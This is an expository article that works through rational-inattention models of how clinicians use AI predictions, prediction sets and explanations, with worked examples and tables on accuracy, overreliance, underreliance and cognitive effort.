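| 0.25 | 0.059 → 0.043 | 0.982 → 0.994 |
| 0.40 | 0.023 → 0.046 | 0.924 → 0.975 |
| 0.50 | 0 → 0.041 | 0.900 → 0.960 |
| 1.00 | 0 → 0.010 | 0.900 → 0.910 |
| 1.20 | 0 → 0 | 0.900 → 0.900 |

Without the machine, a clinician with plenty of attention (λ = 0.25) studies every scan. With its prediction, she can skip two thirds of them, which outweighs the extra work on the rest. A clinician with less attention (λ = 0.5) studies none of these patients' scans without the machine, so the prediction can't save her any effort, but it does identify the third of patients whose scans are now worth studying.

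The last row qualifies the claim. In this example, effort rises only for λ between about 0.33 and 1.18. Above that range, the clinician is too pressed to study even after a positive output, and the machine changes neither her effort nor her accuracy. The people who work harder are therefore constrained, but not too constrained to study when the chance of disease is 30 per cent. If μ⁺ is at least one half and the prior is closer to even odds than μ⁺ is, the machine doesn't add effort at any λ.

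A hospital that buys such software to relieve an overloaded ward could therefore find its staff spending more effort per patient. In the model the staff are still better off, even after counting the value of their attention elsewhere, which λ includes, so time saved is the wrong measure of the software's value.

False positives depend on λ in a less simple way. With a prior of 30 per cent and a μ⁺ of 90 per cent, the machine reduces them only if λ is between about 0.62 and 0.72, and increases them if λ is lower or higher. When it matters more to identify healthy patients correctly, the clinician reports disease less often when working alone, and the machine increases her false positives in a wider range of cases.

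### Machines that err, and cases with three answers

Most real machines are sometimes wrong about what they measure. *Human and Machine* extends the model to allow false positives and false negatives with known probabilities. The splitting argument is unchanged, except that a negative output no longer reduces the belief to zero.

The machine in the opening example was right 90 per cent of the time. Its prediction moves a prior of 20 per cent to 69 per cent if positive and to just under 3 per cent if negative. At λ = 0.5, the clinician accepts the negatives without study and examines the scans of the positives. She is right 94.9 per cent of the time with the machine and 88.1 per cent without it, so the pair is more accurate than either alone. Her effort also falls by about half, from 0.068 to 0.033. The model probably overstates how well the pair does, because it assumes that her signal depends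 on the patient's true state and not on the machine's mistakes. In the model, a shadow that misleads the program is therefore no more likely than any other to mislead her.

An imperfect machine can also add effort when a clinician is already nearly sure of disease. A clinician who is 95 per cent sure reports disease without studying the case. If the same machine's output is negative, her belief drops to 68 per cent, so she studies the case and occasionally clears a sick patient by mistake. False negatives can therefore rise, which could not happen with the error-free machine. False positives and false negatives can't both rise, however, because accuracy would then fall.

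*Human and Machine* applies the same formulas to a clinician who distrusts an accurate machine. It models her belief after the machine's output as a mix of her prior and the belief she ought to have. These results are harder to interpret because they describe what she expects to happen, which differs from what will happen. In the calculation, she misses some sick patients after a negative output, but if the machine is accurate, there are none to miss.

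Another extension adds a third state between the other two, which occurs when X₁ and X₂ disagree, and lets the clinician declare the test inconclusive. Neither machine output now identifies the state, since a positive rules out only the bad state and a negative only the good one. Suppose the middle state has a probability of 80 per cent and the other two have 10 per cent each, with λ still at 0.5. Without the machine, the clinician declares every test inconclusive, makes no effort and is right 80 per cent of the time. With the machine, either output leaves two possible states, with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, and trying to tell them apart is worth the effort. Her accuracy rises to 88.1 per cent and her effort to 0.068, and this time she has to work on every patient. False positives and false negatives both increase, but she makes fewer errors overall because she stops declaring every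 test inconclusive.

### A list of candidate answers

When there are many possible diagnoses, a short list from a machine may be more useful than a single diagnosis. Conformal prediction is a popular way of producing such lists, called prediction sets. The developer takes past cases that the program was not trained on and scores each by how badly the correct label fitted the program's output, for example as one minus the probability the program gave that label. The developer then sets a limit that 95 per cent of these scores fall within, with a small correction for sample size. For a new patient, the set contains every label whose score is within that limit. If new cases resemble the old ones, 95 per cent of the sets will include the correct label.

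*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists rational inattention among the ways a person might use a prediction set. Someone choosing among about 1,000 labels, as in an image-labelling study the paper cites, would find it very laborious to identify the right one. The set narrows the options without any effort on her part, so she can focus on the labels that remain. Hullman and colleagues assume that the effort of finding the answer unaided is proportional to the number of labels, which suits a person who checks them one by one. If effort is instead proportional to the reduction in entropy, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels. Going from 1,000 equally likely labels to five then reduces the uncertainty from 6.9 nats to 1.6.

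Prediction sets make it easier to find the right answer. As before, this reduces effort for people who were already doing the work, but may increase it for people who had given up. With n equally likely labels and a payoff of 1 for the right one, the logit formula gives an accuracy of e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + n − 1). At λ = 0.5 and 1,000 labels, a person is right 0.7 per cent of the time with an effort of 0.004, so she is doing little more than guessing. If a set cuts the labels to five, her effort rises to 0.237 and her accuracy to 65 per cent, or 62 per cent if one set in twenty omits the right answer and she never looks outside it. At λ = 0.1, she would reach 96 per cent accuracy without the set, and the set lowers her effort from 0.64 to 0.16.

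All this assumes that the person interprets the set correctly, which is harder than it looks. The 95 per cent is an average over patients, not the probability that this particular set contains the answer. The rate may be higher for common presentations and lower for rare ones. The set also doesn't indicate which of its members is most likely. Suppose the prior probabilities of diseases A, B and C are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the set is {B, C}. Hullman and colleagues describe a plausible rule that gives the set 95 per cent, divides this between B and C in proportion to their priors, and leaves 5 per cent for A. The result is 63 per cent for B and 32 per cent for C. But the rule assumes that the program sorts patients into groups that never overlap, whereas the same program might produce {A, B} for the next patient. If the sets overlap, beliefs formed this way may not average out to the prior,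 and the guarantee that accuracy cannot fall then no longer applies.

The set's effect also depends on when people look at it. In the image-labelling study, some participants looked at the set before the picture, as the model assumes. Others chose a label first and then used the set to check it. They had already made the effort by then, so the set could not reduce it, but it could still help them catch a mistake.

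### Coarse and detailed predictions

*Human and Machine* assumes that taking in the machine's output requires no effort. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, drops this assumption and compares a more informative prediction with a less informative one. The comparison arises from a choice in training. Developers can train a program to estimate probabilities as well as it can and leave the user to weigh the harms of each kind of error, or they can build those harms into training, for example by penalising a missed disease more than a false alarm. Gans shows that, under certain conditions on the training process, the second method produces less informative predictions, with probabilities that stay closer to the prior.

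If reading is free, the more informative prediction is at least as good for every user, again by convexity. Gans then charges the user λ for each unit of information the prediction gives her about the state, and lets her either take in the whole prediction or ignore it. The less informative prediction is now better for her if

λ > expected payoff lost / information saved

provided that she would use either one.

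For example, suppose the prior is even odds, and a clinician ends up 95 per cent sure one way or the other after taking in the detailed prediction, or 85 per cent sure after taking in the coarse one. With the coarse prediction, her expected payoff is 0.10 lower but she processes 0.224 fewer nats of information, so the two are equally good at λ = 0.45. Above that, she does better with the coarse one. She would ignore the detailed prediction from λ = 0.91, but would keep using the coarse one until λ reached 1.29. Gans suggests that this may be one reason people neglect good advice. He cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists often overrode confident machine predictions, although they knew that the probabilities were well calibrated.

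Mutual information is a strange measure of reading effort, though. Both predictions in the example could be a single word, "disease" or "healthy", with the detailed one right more often, yet the formula assigns more effort to reading the more accurate word. The measure makes more sense for a prediction that takes work to interpret, such as a table of probabilities for a dozen conditions, but even then the effort presumably depends on the table's layout as well as on how much it reveals about the patient.

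The result also depends on users having to process the whole prediction. Gans points out that if they could skim it without effort, a detailed prediction could never be worse than a coarse one, because they could reduce it to the coarse one themselves. The developer can also do this for them by training the program to estimate probabilities as well as possible and then displaying them in a few risk bands.

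The net-value curve shows where those bands should go if the clinician can still study the scan afterwards. The curve is straight outside the search interval, so merging predictions there does not reduce her net value. At λ = 0.5, a clinician who sees "under 10 per cent" reports "no disease" whether the exact figure is 2 or 8. The curve bends inside the interval, so merging predictions there does reduce her net value. If half of the patients in a band have a 20 per cent chance of disease and half have a 50 per cent chance, and the display gives 35 per cent for all of them, her net value falls from 0.765 to 0.740. Ignoring any saving in reading effort, the best display for her has one wide band at each end of the scale and finer gradations in the middle.

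## Explanations as evidence about the machine's reliability

A prediction, whether coarse or detailed, is evidence about the patient, while an explanation can also be evidence about the machine. *Beyond the Black Box* (accepted by *Management Science*) treats explanations only as evidence about the machine, so an explanation changes the clinician's view of the patient only by changing how much she trusts the prediction.

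### The set-up

As in the opening example, the machine is reliable with probability θ and otherwise no better than a coin toss, so overall it is right with probability (1 + θ)/2.

The explanation looks either good or bad. On a lung scan, a good one might be a heatmap that highlights a plausible shadow, and a bad one might highlight a rib. The explanation is good with probability ξ if the machine is reliable and with probability 1 − ξ if it is guessing. At ξ = 1/2, a good explanation is equally likely from either type of machine, so the explanation carries no information and the clinician is back at the black-box benchmark. At ξ = 1, the explanation reveals which type of machine she has.

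The paper's online companion illustrates ξ with a maze adapted from Vasconcelos and colleagues. At ξ = 1, the person sees either an unbroken route to the suggested exit or clear signs that the suggestion has no sound basis, for example that the machine picks the exit farthest from the start in a straight line. That exit may still be correct by luck. At lower values of ξ, the highlighted route runs back from the exit but stops short of the start, so the person cannot be sure the two connect.

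The model also assumes that when the machine guesses, the explanation for a correct guess looks no more convincing than the explanation for an incorrect one. This is a strong assumption for heatmaps, because when a program guesses that a scan is positive, the red patch is more likely to fall on something suspicious if there really is a tumour. For now, the model also assumes that the clinician knows θ and ξ and that reading the explanation takes no effort.

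### Four posteriors

Two predictions and two kinds of explanation give four combinations, each with its own posterior. The posteriors are easiest to write as odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. A prior of 65 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86.

Let r be the odds that the machine is reliable, given the explanation but before the clinician takes the prediction into account:

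- after a good explanation, r = θξ / ((1 − θ)(1 − ξ))
- after a bad explanation, r = θ(1 − ξ) / ((1 − θ)ξ)

A positive prediction then multiplies her odds of disease by 1 + 2r, and a negative one divides them by 1 + 2r. A sick patient gets a positive prediction whenever the machine is reliable, and half the time when its prediction is a coin toss. A healthy patient gets one only when the prediction is a coin toss, and then half the time. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1 + 2r.

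The companion to *Beyond the Black Box* writes the same posteriors as fractions. After a positive prediction with a good explanation, for instance, the probability of disease is

(μθξ + ½μ(1 − θ)(1 − ξ)) / (μθξ + ½(1 − θ)(1 − ξ))

where the denominator is the share of all patients who get this combination.

Take a prior of 65 per cent, θ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, so that the machine is right 75 per cent of the time. The posteriors are:

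| ξ | Positive, good | Positive, bad | Negative, good | Negative, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.848 | 0.848 | 0.382 | 0.382 |
| 0.55 | 0.865 | 0.830 | 0.350 | 0.413 |
| 0.70 | 0.913 | 0.775 | 0.247 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.694 | 0.089 | 0.603 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.650 | 0 | 0.650 |

As ξ rises, good explanations move her belief towards certainty and bad ones move it back towards the prior. A bad explanation never moves her belief past the prior, because even a positive prediction that she is sure was a coin toss is no evidence that the patient is healthy.

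Whatever the value of ξ, the two posteriors that follow a positive prediction average 84.8 per cent, and the two that follow a negative prediction average 38.2 per cent, weighted by how often each occurs. A more dependable explanation only spreads the two posteriors in each pair further apart around their average.

### When the prediction leaves work to do

At λ = 0.5 the search interval runs from 11.9 to 88.1 per cent. Both black-box posteriors, 84.8 and 38.2 per cent, are inside it, so the clinician still studies the scan whatever the machine predicts. *Beyond the Black Box* calls the machine's prediction and the person's own judgment complementary when this holds, and derives its main results for that case.

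Without an explanation, r is θ/(1 − θ), so a prediction multiplies or divides the odds by (1 + θ)/(1 − θ). Complementarity requires that neither step takes her out of the search interval, which means that the prior odds must lie

- above (1 + θ)/(1 − θ) × e^(−1/λ), and
- below (1 − θ)/(1 + θ) × e^(1/λ).

In the example, a prediction changes the odds by a factor of 3, and the condition holds for priors between 29 and 71 per cent. For a prior of 65 per cent, it holds if λ is below 0.58.

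The range of suitable priors shrinks as the machine improves, and it vanishes when θ reaches (e^(1/λ) − 1)/(e^(1/λ) + 1), which is 0.76 at λ = 0.5. A machine with that θ is right 88.1 per cent of the time, exactly as often as the clinician when she studies cases on her own. Complementarity always requires a machine that is less accurate than the person would be after studying the case unaided. The machine in the opening example, which was right 90 per cent of the time, therefore fails the condition at λ = 0.5 for every prior. The main results concern machines that are less accurate than the unaided person, but in many applications the machine is more accurate.

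### Why reliance changes only past a threshold

*Beyond the Black Box* measures overreliance as the share of all decisions that are false positives after a positive prediction or false negatives after a negative one. Underreliance is the share that are false negatives after a positive prediction or false positives after a negative one. In Theorem 1, accuracy, overreliance and underreliance stay constant as ξ rises to a first threshold. Above that threshold, accuracy and underreliance rise with ξ and overreliance falls, and all three change faster above a second threshold.

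In the example, the results are:

| ξ | Accuracy | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.881 | 0.099 | 0.020 |
| 0.55 | 0.881 | 0.099 | 0.020 |
| 0.70 | 0.891 | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| 0.90 | 0.915 | 0.059 | 0.026 |
| 1.00 | 0.940 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The proof relies on the error curves being straight lines inside the search interval. As the clinician's belief rises, false positives increase and false negatives decrease. Suppose the prediction is positive and ξ is only a little above one half. A good explanation raises her belief, so she reports disease more often, which adds false positives and removes false negatives. A bad explanation does the opposite. Because the curves are straight and the average belief is fixed, the effects of good and bad explanations cancel exactly. The same happens after a negative prediction, so accuracy stays at 88.1 per cent.

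The cancelling stops when a positive prediction with a good explanation raises her belief above 88.1 per cent. She then reports disease without studying the scan. Every healthy patient in this group becomes a false positive, but the share of healthy patients shrinks as her belief rises. The curve for false positives therefore peaks at the upper bound of the interval. When two beliefs lie on either side of this peak, moving them further apart lowers the average share of false positives, so overreliance falls.

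The curve for false negatives reaches zero at the same bound and stays there. After a good explanation, the clinician already accepts every positive prediction, so her mistaken rejections cannot fall any further. After a bad one, she still grows more sceptical as ξ rises and rejects more correct positive predictions. Underreliance therefore rises, because fewer mistaken rejections after good explanations no longer offset this increase.

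Overreliance falls by more than underreliance rises because accuracy is constant inside the interval and increases outside it. At the second threshold, her belief falls below 11.9 per cent after a negative prediction with a good explanation, and the same argument applies with sick and healthy patients swapped. After a bad explanation, her posterior always stays inside the interval because it moves towards the prior, which is also inside.

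For a prior above one half, the thresholds are the values of ξ at which, after a good explanation,

- 1 + 2r = e^(1/λ) × (1 − μ)/μ (first threshold)
- 1 + 2r = e^(1/λ) × μ/(1 − μ) (second threshold)

The two swap places when the prior is below one half and coincide when it is exactly one half. In the example, r has to reach 1.49 and then 6.36, which gives thresholds of 0.598 and 0.864. More than half of the total gain in accuracy comes above 0.864. If only 30 per cent of machines were reliable, the thresholds would rise to 0.78 and 0.94. Thus the less the clinician initially trusts a machine, the more dependable its explanations must be before they change her decisions.

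When ξ = 1, the clinician learns in half of all cases that the machine is reliable, follows it and makes no errors. In the other half, she learns that its advice is a coin toss, studies the scan as if she were alone, and is wrong 11.9 per cent of the time. The coin toss matches half of those errors, so overreliance and underreliance are each a quarter of 11.9 per cent, or (1 − θ)/(2(e^(1/λ) + 1)) in general. Overreliance falls to this value as ξ rises to 1, while underreliance rises to it, so overreliance is larger at every lower ξ.

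Many experiments may find no effect because their explanations were too weak a sign of reliability, which would put them on the flat stretch. This is hard to test because nobody knows the ξ of a typical heatmap. An effect of exactly zero also depends on the flat floor of the accuracy curve. That floor comes from the assumed form of the attention cost, and Dean and Neligh's experiments only partly support it. If accuracy instead dips around even odds, weak explanations would probably improve it slightly. In the model, they can also save effort even when they leave accuracy unchanged.

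### Time pressure, hard tasks and low stakes

According to the abstract of *Beyond the Black Box*, explanations have a larger effect when the person is more cognitively constrained, the task is complex or the stakes are lower. In the model, all three conditions amount to a higher λ. Halving the payoffs, for example, works like doubling λ.

A hurried clinician stops studying at a lower level of confidence. A good explanation can therefore more easily take her past the point where she would have stopped, and it improves more on what she would have achieved herself. The table shows the change from the black box to ξ = 0.9, with the prior and θ as before:

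| λ | Accuracy | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.982 → 0.982 | 0.014 → 0.014 | 0.004 → 0.004 |
| 0.40 | 0.924 → 0.939 | 0.060 → 0.044 | 0.016 → 0.017 |
| 0.50 | 0.881 → 0.915 | 0.099 → 0.059 | 0.020 → 0.026 |
| 0.58 | 0.849 → 0.899 | 0.130 → 0.068 | 0.021 → 0.032 |

The explanation has no effect until λ exceeds 0.28. A positive prediction with a good explanation can make the clinician at most 97.2 per cent sure. When λ is below 0.28, she studies until she is surer than that, so she still wants to look for herself.

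A larger effect on accuracy is not always worth more. If λ is 0.25 and a correct report earns 1, this explanation adds nothing. If a correct report earns 0.5, the clinician behaves as if λ were 0.5, and the explanation raises her accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Each extra correct report is worth half as much, however, so her payoff rises by about 0.017, before counting any change in effort.

The companion proves the result only under complementarity, which ends at λ = 0.58 in this example, and the result does not hold much beyond that point. At λ = 1, the clinician accepts every positive black-box prediction without study. An explanation with ξ = 0.9 then raises her accuracy from 79.8 to 84.1 per cent, a gain of 4.2 points before rounding, compared with 5.1 at λ = 0.58. So explanations improve accuracy most for people who are busy, but not so busy that they would otherwise accept the machine's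 predictions without study.

### What the reliance measures count

The whole increase in underreliance with better explanations comes from cases in which the machine was guessing and happened to be right. With the black box, the clinician wrongly rejects a reliable machine in 1.4 per cent of all cases and a correct guess in 0.7 per cent. With perfect explanations, she never rejects a reliable machine, but she rejects correct guesses in 3.0 per cent of all cases. She is right to ignore a machine that is only guessing, but her own study of the scan then sometimes leads her to the wrong answer.

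The overreliance that remains at ξ = 1 is also a coincidence. The clinician knows that the machine's prediction is no better than chance and ignores it, but when she makes an error, the prediction matches her wrong answer half the time. Vasconcelos and colleagues measure overreliance as the share of wrong predictions that people accept. On that measure, hers falls from 39 per cent to 12 per cent, her error rate when she works alone.

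To remove such coincidences, the companion to *Beyond the Black Box* defines *net* overreliance and *net* underreliance. Each subtracts a benchmark meant to capture the errors the person would have made without the machine. For overreliance, the benchmark uses her error rates when working alone: her false-positive rate times the share of positive predictions, plus her false-negative rate times the share of negative ones. For underreliance, the two shares are swapped. In the example, the benchmarks are 6.3 and 5.6 per cent. Net overreliance falls from +3.6 per cent with the black box to −3.3 per cent with perfect explanations, while net underreliance rises from −3.6 to −2.6 per cent. The companion concludes that when ξ is high enough, the usual order reverses and net underreliance exceeds net overreliance. In the example, this happens above about 0.98.

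The benchmarks are flawed, however, because they multiply the clinician's false positives by the share of positive predictions among all patients, 57.5 per cent. False positives occur only in healthy patients, and the machine labels only 25 per cent of those patients positive. It also labels 25 per cent of sick patients negative. A quarter of the errors she makes alone would therefore match a wrong prediction and three quarters would contradict a right one, which gives benchmarks of 3.0 and 8.9 per cent.

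| | Black box | Perfect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Net overreliance, companion's benchmark | +0.036 | −0.033 |
| Net underreliance, companion's benchmark | −0.036 | −0.026 |
| Net overreliance, corrected benchmark | +0.069 | 0 |
| Net underreliance, corrected benchmark | −0.069 | −0.060 |

The correction removes the reversal. Net overreliance is never negative and reaches zero exactly at ξ = 1, when the machine misleads nobody. Net underreliance is negative at every ξ, because a clinician working alone disagrees with the machine's correct predictions far more often than one who sees them. Better explanations make net underreliance slightly less negative, again because the clinician stops following the machine's lucky guesses.

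The accuracy results still hold, because they don't depend on how the remaining errors are labelled. But an experimenter who finds more underreliance with explanations than without should check which predictions people rejected before concluding that the explanations made people too sceptical.

### When the prediction settles half of the cases

In one extension of the model, a negative prediction alone takes the clinician out of the search interval, so she clears the patient at once. She studies the scan and reads the explanation only if the prediction is positive. This behavior is closer to how people use screening software, and it violates complementarity.

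*Beyond the Black Box* proves that the pattern still holds with a single threshold. At a prior of 25 per cent, with θ and λ both still 0.5, nothing changes until ξ reaches about 0.91. As ξ rises from there to 1, accuracy rises from 89.3 to 90.8 per cent, overreliance falls from 8.5 to 6.8 per cent and underreliance rises from 2.2 to 2.5 per cent.

Most of the remaining overreliance occurs when the machine wrongly labels sick patients negative. The clinician could catch many of these errors if she also read the explanations of negative predictions. At ξ = 1, a bad explanation after a negative prediction would return her belief to 25 per cent, where studying the scan is worthwhile. Reading these explanations too would bring her accuracy to 94.0 per cent. Skipping them makes sense only if reading them takes enough effort, and the extension assumes that she skips them instead of deriving this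 from the model.

### Unequal harms

The analysis so far has assumed that both kinds of correct report are worth the same. If their values differ, the search interval shifts towards one end of the scale, but both error curves still bend at the interval's bounds, with false positives peaking at the upper bound and false negatives at the lower one. The results for reliance therefore hold for any harms. Overreliance and underreliance are constant at first, and then one falls and the other rises.

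The companion also states that accuracy still rises past the first threshold. Its proof assumes that accuracy always rises more slowly inside the interval than beyond its upper bound, and treats the lower bound the same way. Both hold only if the interval contains even odds. At λ = 0.5, with a missed disease counted as a loss of 1, it does as long as a missed disease is at most about 3.2 times as harmful as a false alarm.

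In the earlier example, a missed disease does nine times the harm of a false alarm, and the search interval runs from 3 to 22 per cent. Suppose 7 per cent of patients have the disease and θ is 0.4. The black-box posteriors are 14.9 per cent after a positive prediction and 3.1 per cent after a negative one. Both lie within the search interval, so complementarity holds, though only just. At ξ = 0.67, the explanation lowers accuracy from 81.6 to 80.6 per cent. After a negative prediction, a bad explanation leads the clinician to raise more false alarms. A good explanation reduces her false alarms to zero, but they cannot fall any further, so the reduction does not offset the increase.

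The explanation still raises her net value, but a researcher who counted only her correct reports would conclude that it had done harm. In medicine, where errors often differ this much in the harm they cause, accuracy is a poor measure of whether explanations work.

### Machines that are easier to explain but less accurate

A program that people can understand may be less accurate than one they can't. *Beyond the Black Box* models this trade-off by assuming that a reliable machine sometimes makes errors, and makes them more often when its explanation is good than when it is bad. Raising ξ then makes good explanations of a reliable machine more common, which also makes its errors more common.

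Suppose a reliable machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time when its explanation is good and never when its explanation is bad, with a prior of 65 per cent and θ and λ both 0.5 as before. The first threshold moves from 0.60 to 0.75, since a good explanation is now weaker evidence that the prediction is right. There is no second threshold, because even at ξ = 1 a negative prediction with a good explanation leaves a 17 per cent chance of disease, so the clinician keeps studying those patients. Accuracy rises from 88.1 per cent with the black box to 90.0 per cent at ξ = 1, compared with 94.0 per cent without the trade-off. Over the same range, overreliance falls from 9.5 to 6.8 per cent and underreliance rises from 2.4 to 3.1 per cent.

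If a reliable machine is wrong more than about 20 per cent of the time when its explanation is good, no level of ξ improves accuracy. Accuracy doesn't fall either, because the clinician makes up for the weaker machine with her own study. But overreliance still falls, with no threshold that ξ must first reach. A less accurate machine changes her belief less, so she follows it less often, whether it is right or wrong. In the companion's numerical analysis, the reduction in overreliance is smallest when the machine's error rate is moderate and grows again as the machine gets worse. If overreliance falls after an explainable program is introduced, people may therefore have learned to spot its bad predictions, or they may only have noticed that the new program is worse.

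## When explanations add to cognitive effort

An explanation can change how much work a case takes even when it doesn't change accuracy or reliance. But the model's results on effort are easy to misread, because "effort" has a narrower meaning in the model than on a hospital ward.

### Effort, load and fatigue

In the model, the clinician's effort is λ times the information she takes from the scan. Effort is measured in the same units as the payoff, so if a correct report is worth 1, an effort of 0.08 is as bad for her as getting eight fewer reports right in every hundred.

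Psychologists who study cognitive load focus on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* defines load as the total working-memory resources that a learning task requires, and divides it into two parts that add together. *Intrinsic* load comes from the material itself and depends on how many elements a person must keep in mind together and how much they interact. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* contrasts the bold and italic buttons in a spreadsheet program, which people can learn one at a time, with statistical analysis, where the steps depend on each other. *The impact of system interaction quality on learning outcomes* attributes *extraneous* load to the way information is presented or organised. For the clinician, relating a shadow to the patient's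 age and an earlier film is intrinsic load, while a display that puts the heatmap on one screen and its legend on another adds extraneous load.

Fatigue builds up over many cases, so the model, which covers a single case, does not include it. Trujillo (2019), in *Mental Effort and Information-Processing Costs*, defines mental effort as the controlled use of information-processing resources and gives the harm done by mental fatigue as a practical reason for measuring effort.

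The abstract of *Beyond the Black Box* nevertheless infers longer processing time and more fatigue from a higher cognitive burden. This follows only if load rises with the amount of information a person takes in, for which there is some support. *Eye pupil signals information gain* proposes measuring mental effort by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between a person's earlier and later beliefs, a measure of how far the beliefs have moved, and links it to the widening of the pupil. *Resourceful Event-Predictive Inference* points out that this divergence, averaged over the possible evidence, is a form of mutual information, so it is the same quantity that the model multiplies by λ. *Information Theory and Cognition*, a review, gives a physical reason to expect such a link, because updating beliefs takes neural activity, which uses energy. But Trujillo warns that the usual signs of effort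 are indirect and also respond to general arousal, so a wide pupil doesn't necessarily mean someone has learned a lot.

λ also has to stay the same in the comparison. A longer queue, for example, raises λ without making the scan any harder to read. If λ is fixed, more effort does mean more information from the scan and, if she works at a steady pace, more time.

Modelling fatigue requires the further assumption that effort on one case carries over to the next. A modeller could let λ rise over a shift. In *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) instead propose a theory in which cognitive load depletes the user's autonomy.

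### Why weak explanations save effort

When the clinician's belief is inside the search interval, she always studies the scan until she reaches the same level of certainty, which is 88.1 per cent at λ = 0.5. The information she needs is therefore fixed by her prior. From a prior of 65 per cent, it is H(μ) − φ, or about 0.28 nats. With θ = 0.5, the machine's prediction supplies 0.12 of this on average, and she must get the other 0.16 from the scan, which takes an effort of 0.081. If an explanation supplies some of that 0.16, she needs that much less from the scan.

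Theorem 2 in *Beyond the Black Box* shows that the decision-maker's effort falls as ξ rises from one half to the first threshold. Below that threshold, explanations don't change accuracy or reliance. The proof uses the concavity of entropy, which implies that her uncertainty, averaged over good and bad explanations, is lower after reading one than before. Since she always stops at the same remaining uncertainty φ, the explanation reduces her effort by λ times the information it contains.

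The explanation reduces effort only slightly. At ξ = 0.55 it contains 0.0016 nats, and effort falls from 0.0813 to 0.0805. At the first threshold, ξ = 0.598, effort is 0.0783, still a reduction of less than 4 per cent. When ξ is near one half, the information in an explanation grows roughly with the square of ξ's distance from one half, so slightly informative explanations contain almost none. An experimenter measuring load with a questionnaire would probably miss a reduction this small.

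### When a bad explanation reopens the case

Above the first threshold, a positive prediction with a good explanation makes the clinician surer than 88.1 per cent. She would have stopped studying at 88.1 per cent, so the additional certainty makes her report more accurate but saves her no work. If we call this additional certainty the surplus, then under complementarity the change from the black box is

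change in effort = λ × (surplus − information in the explanation)

For each combination of prediction and explanation that moves her out of the search interval, her entropy there is subtracted from φ, and the difference is multiplied by how often the combination occurs. The surplus is the sum of these products.

At ξ = 0.75 the explanation contains 0.040 nats. At λ = 0.5 the surplus is smaller than this, at 0.033, so effort falls slightly, from 0.081 to 0.078. At λ = 0.57 the clinician would stop studying at 85.3 per cent, which raises the surplus to 0.049, and effort rises from 0.062 to 0.068. Accuracy also rises, from 85.3 to 87.6 per cent, and her net value increases by about 0.018 despite the extra effort.

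The extra work at λ = 0.57 comes from bad explanations of positive predictions:

| Prediction and explanation | Share of cases | Probability of disease | Effort per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, no explanation | 0.575 | 0.848 | 0.005 |
| Positive, good | 0.306 | 0.929 | 0 |
| Positive, bad | 0.269 | 0.756 | 0.078 |
| Negative, no explanation | 0.425 | 0.382 | 0.141 |
| Negative, good | 0.194 | 0.210 | 0.054 |
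| Negative, bad | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.156 |

Without an explanation, a positive prediction makes her 84.8 per cent sure of disease. This is just short of 85.3 per cent, so she puts very little effort into examining the scan, and a good explanation can save her only that effort. A bad explanation lowers her belief to 75.6 per cent, so she has to study the scan properly, with about 17 times the effort. Averaged over all patients, explanations raise effort after positive predictions from 0.003 to 0.021 and lower it after negative predictions from 0.060 to 0.047, so total effort rises.

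More dependable explanations don't change effort in a consistent direction:

| ξ | Effort at λ = 0.5 | Effort at λ = 0.57 | Accuracy at λ = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0813 | 0.0625 | 0.853 |
| 0.55 | 0.0805 | 0.0653 | 0.856 |
| 0.65 | 0.0794 | 0.0693 | 0.866 |
| 0.75 | 0.0777 | 0.0676 | 0.876 |
| 0.83 | 0.0721 | 0.0615 | 0.884 |
| 0.90 | 0.0694 | 0.0640 | 0.901 |
| 1.00 | 0.0705 | 0.0653 | 0.926 |

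At λ = 0.57, effort peaks between ξ = 0.65 and 0.70, dips just below the black-box level near the second threshold at 0.83, and then rises again. Theorem 2 allows for this pattern because it shows that effort is concave in ξ on each of the three intervals separated by the two thresholds, so effort can rise and then fall within each one.

What happens as ξ approaches 1 depends on θ. The proof implies that the slope of effort at ξ = 1 is

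λ(H(μ) − φ) × (1 − 2θ)

The first part, λ(H(μ) − φ), is the effort of studying a case using only the prior. The second part, 1 − 2θ, is the rate at which bad explanations become more common as ξ rises. If the machine is more likely to be guessing than to be reliable, better explanations expose more guesses, and the clinician has to study each of those cases from scratch. If the machine is more likely to be reliable, bad explanations become rarer and effort eventually falls.

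### Time pressure and doubt

*Beyond the Black Box* varies λ for a given explanation (Proposition 4). At low λ, the clinician would study until she was surer than even a good explanation could make her. None of the certainty the explanation gives her is then surplus, and the effort saved grows in proportion to λ. For ξ = 0.75, the saving peaks at 0.016 when λ = 0.39. At higher λ, she would stop studying earlier, so more of the certainty from good explanations is surplus. The saving falls to zero at λ ≈ 0.53, above which the explanation adds effort.

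According to Theorem 3, some explanations add effort whenever λ is close enough to the limit of complementarity, which is 0.58 in this example. Near this limit, a positive prediction alone brings the clinician almost to the certainty at which she stops. The black box has already saved most of the work on these cases, so an explanation can do little except reopen some of them. The same happens when the prior is near the edge of the range that complementarity allows.

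In the example, no explanation adds effort if λ is below about 0.51. The explanation with ξ = 0.75 adds effort up to a λ of about 0.66, somewhat beyond the limit of complementarity. Above that, the clinician has so little attention to spare that the extra study after a bad explanation no longer outweighs the effort saved elsewhere. A similar upper limit applied to bare predictions in *Human and Machine*.

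The abstract of *Beyond the Black Box* lists doubt about the machine as another condition under which explanations raise the burden. Doubt determines whether effort rises as ξ approaches 1, but effort can still stay below the black-box level. If θ is 0.3 instead of 0.5 and λ is still 0.57, effort is 0.107 with the black box. It falls to 0.087 at ξ = 0.92 and then climbs to 0.091 at ξ = 1, so even perfect explanations save work overall. A clinician who doubts the machine studies more to begin with, because its predictions leave her less sure, so an explanation can save her more work. In this example, explanations add to her work because of time pressure, not doubt alone.

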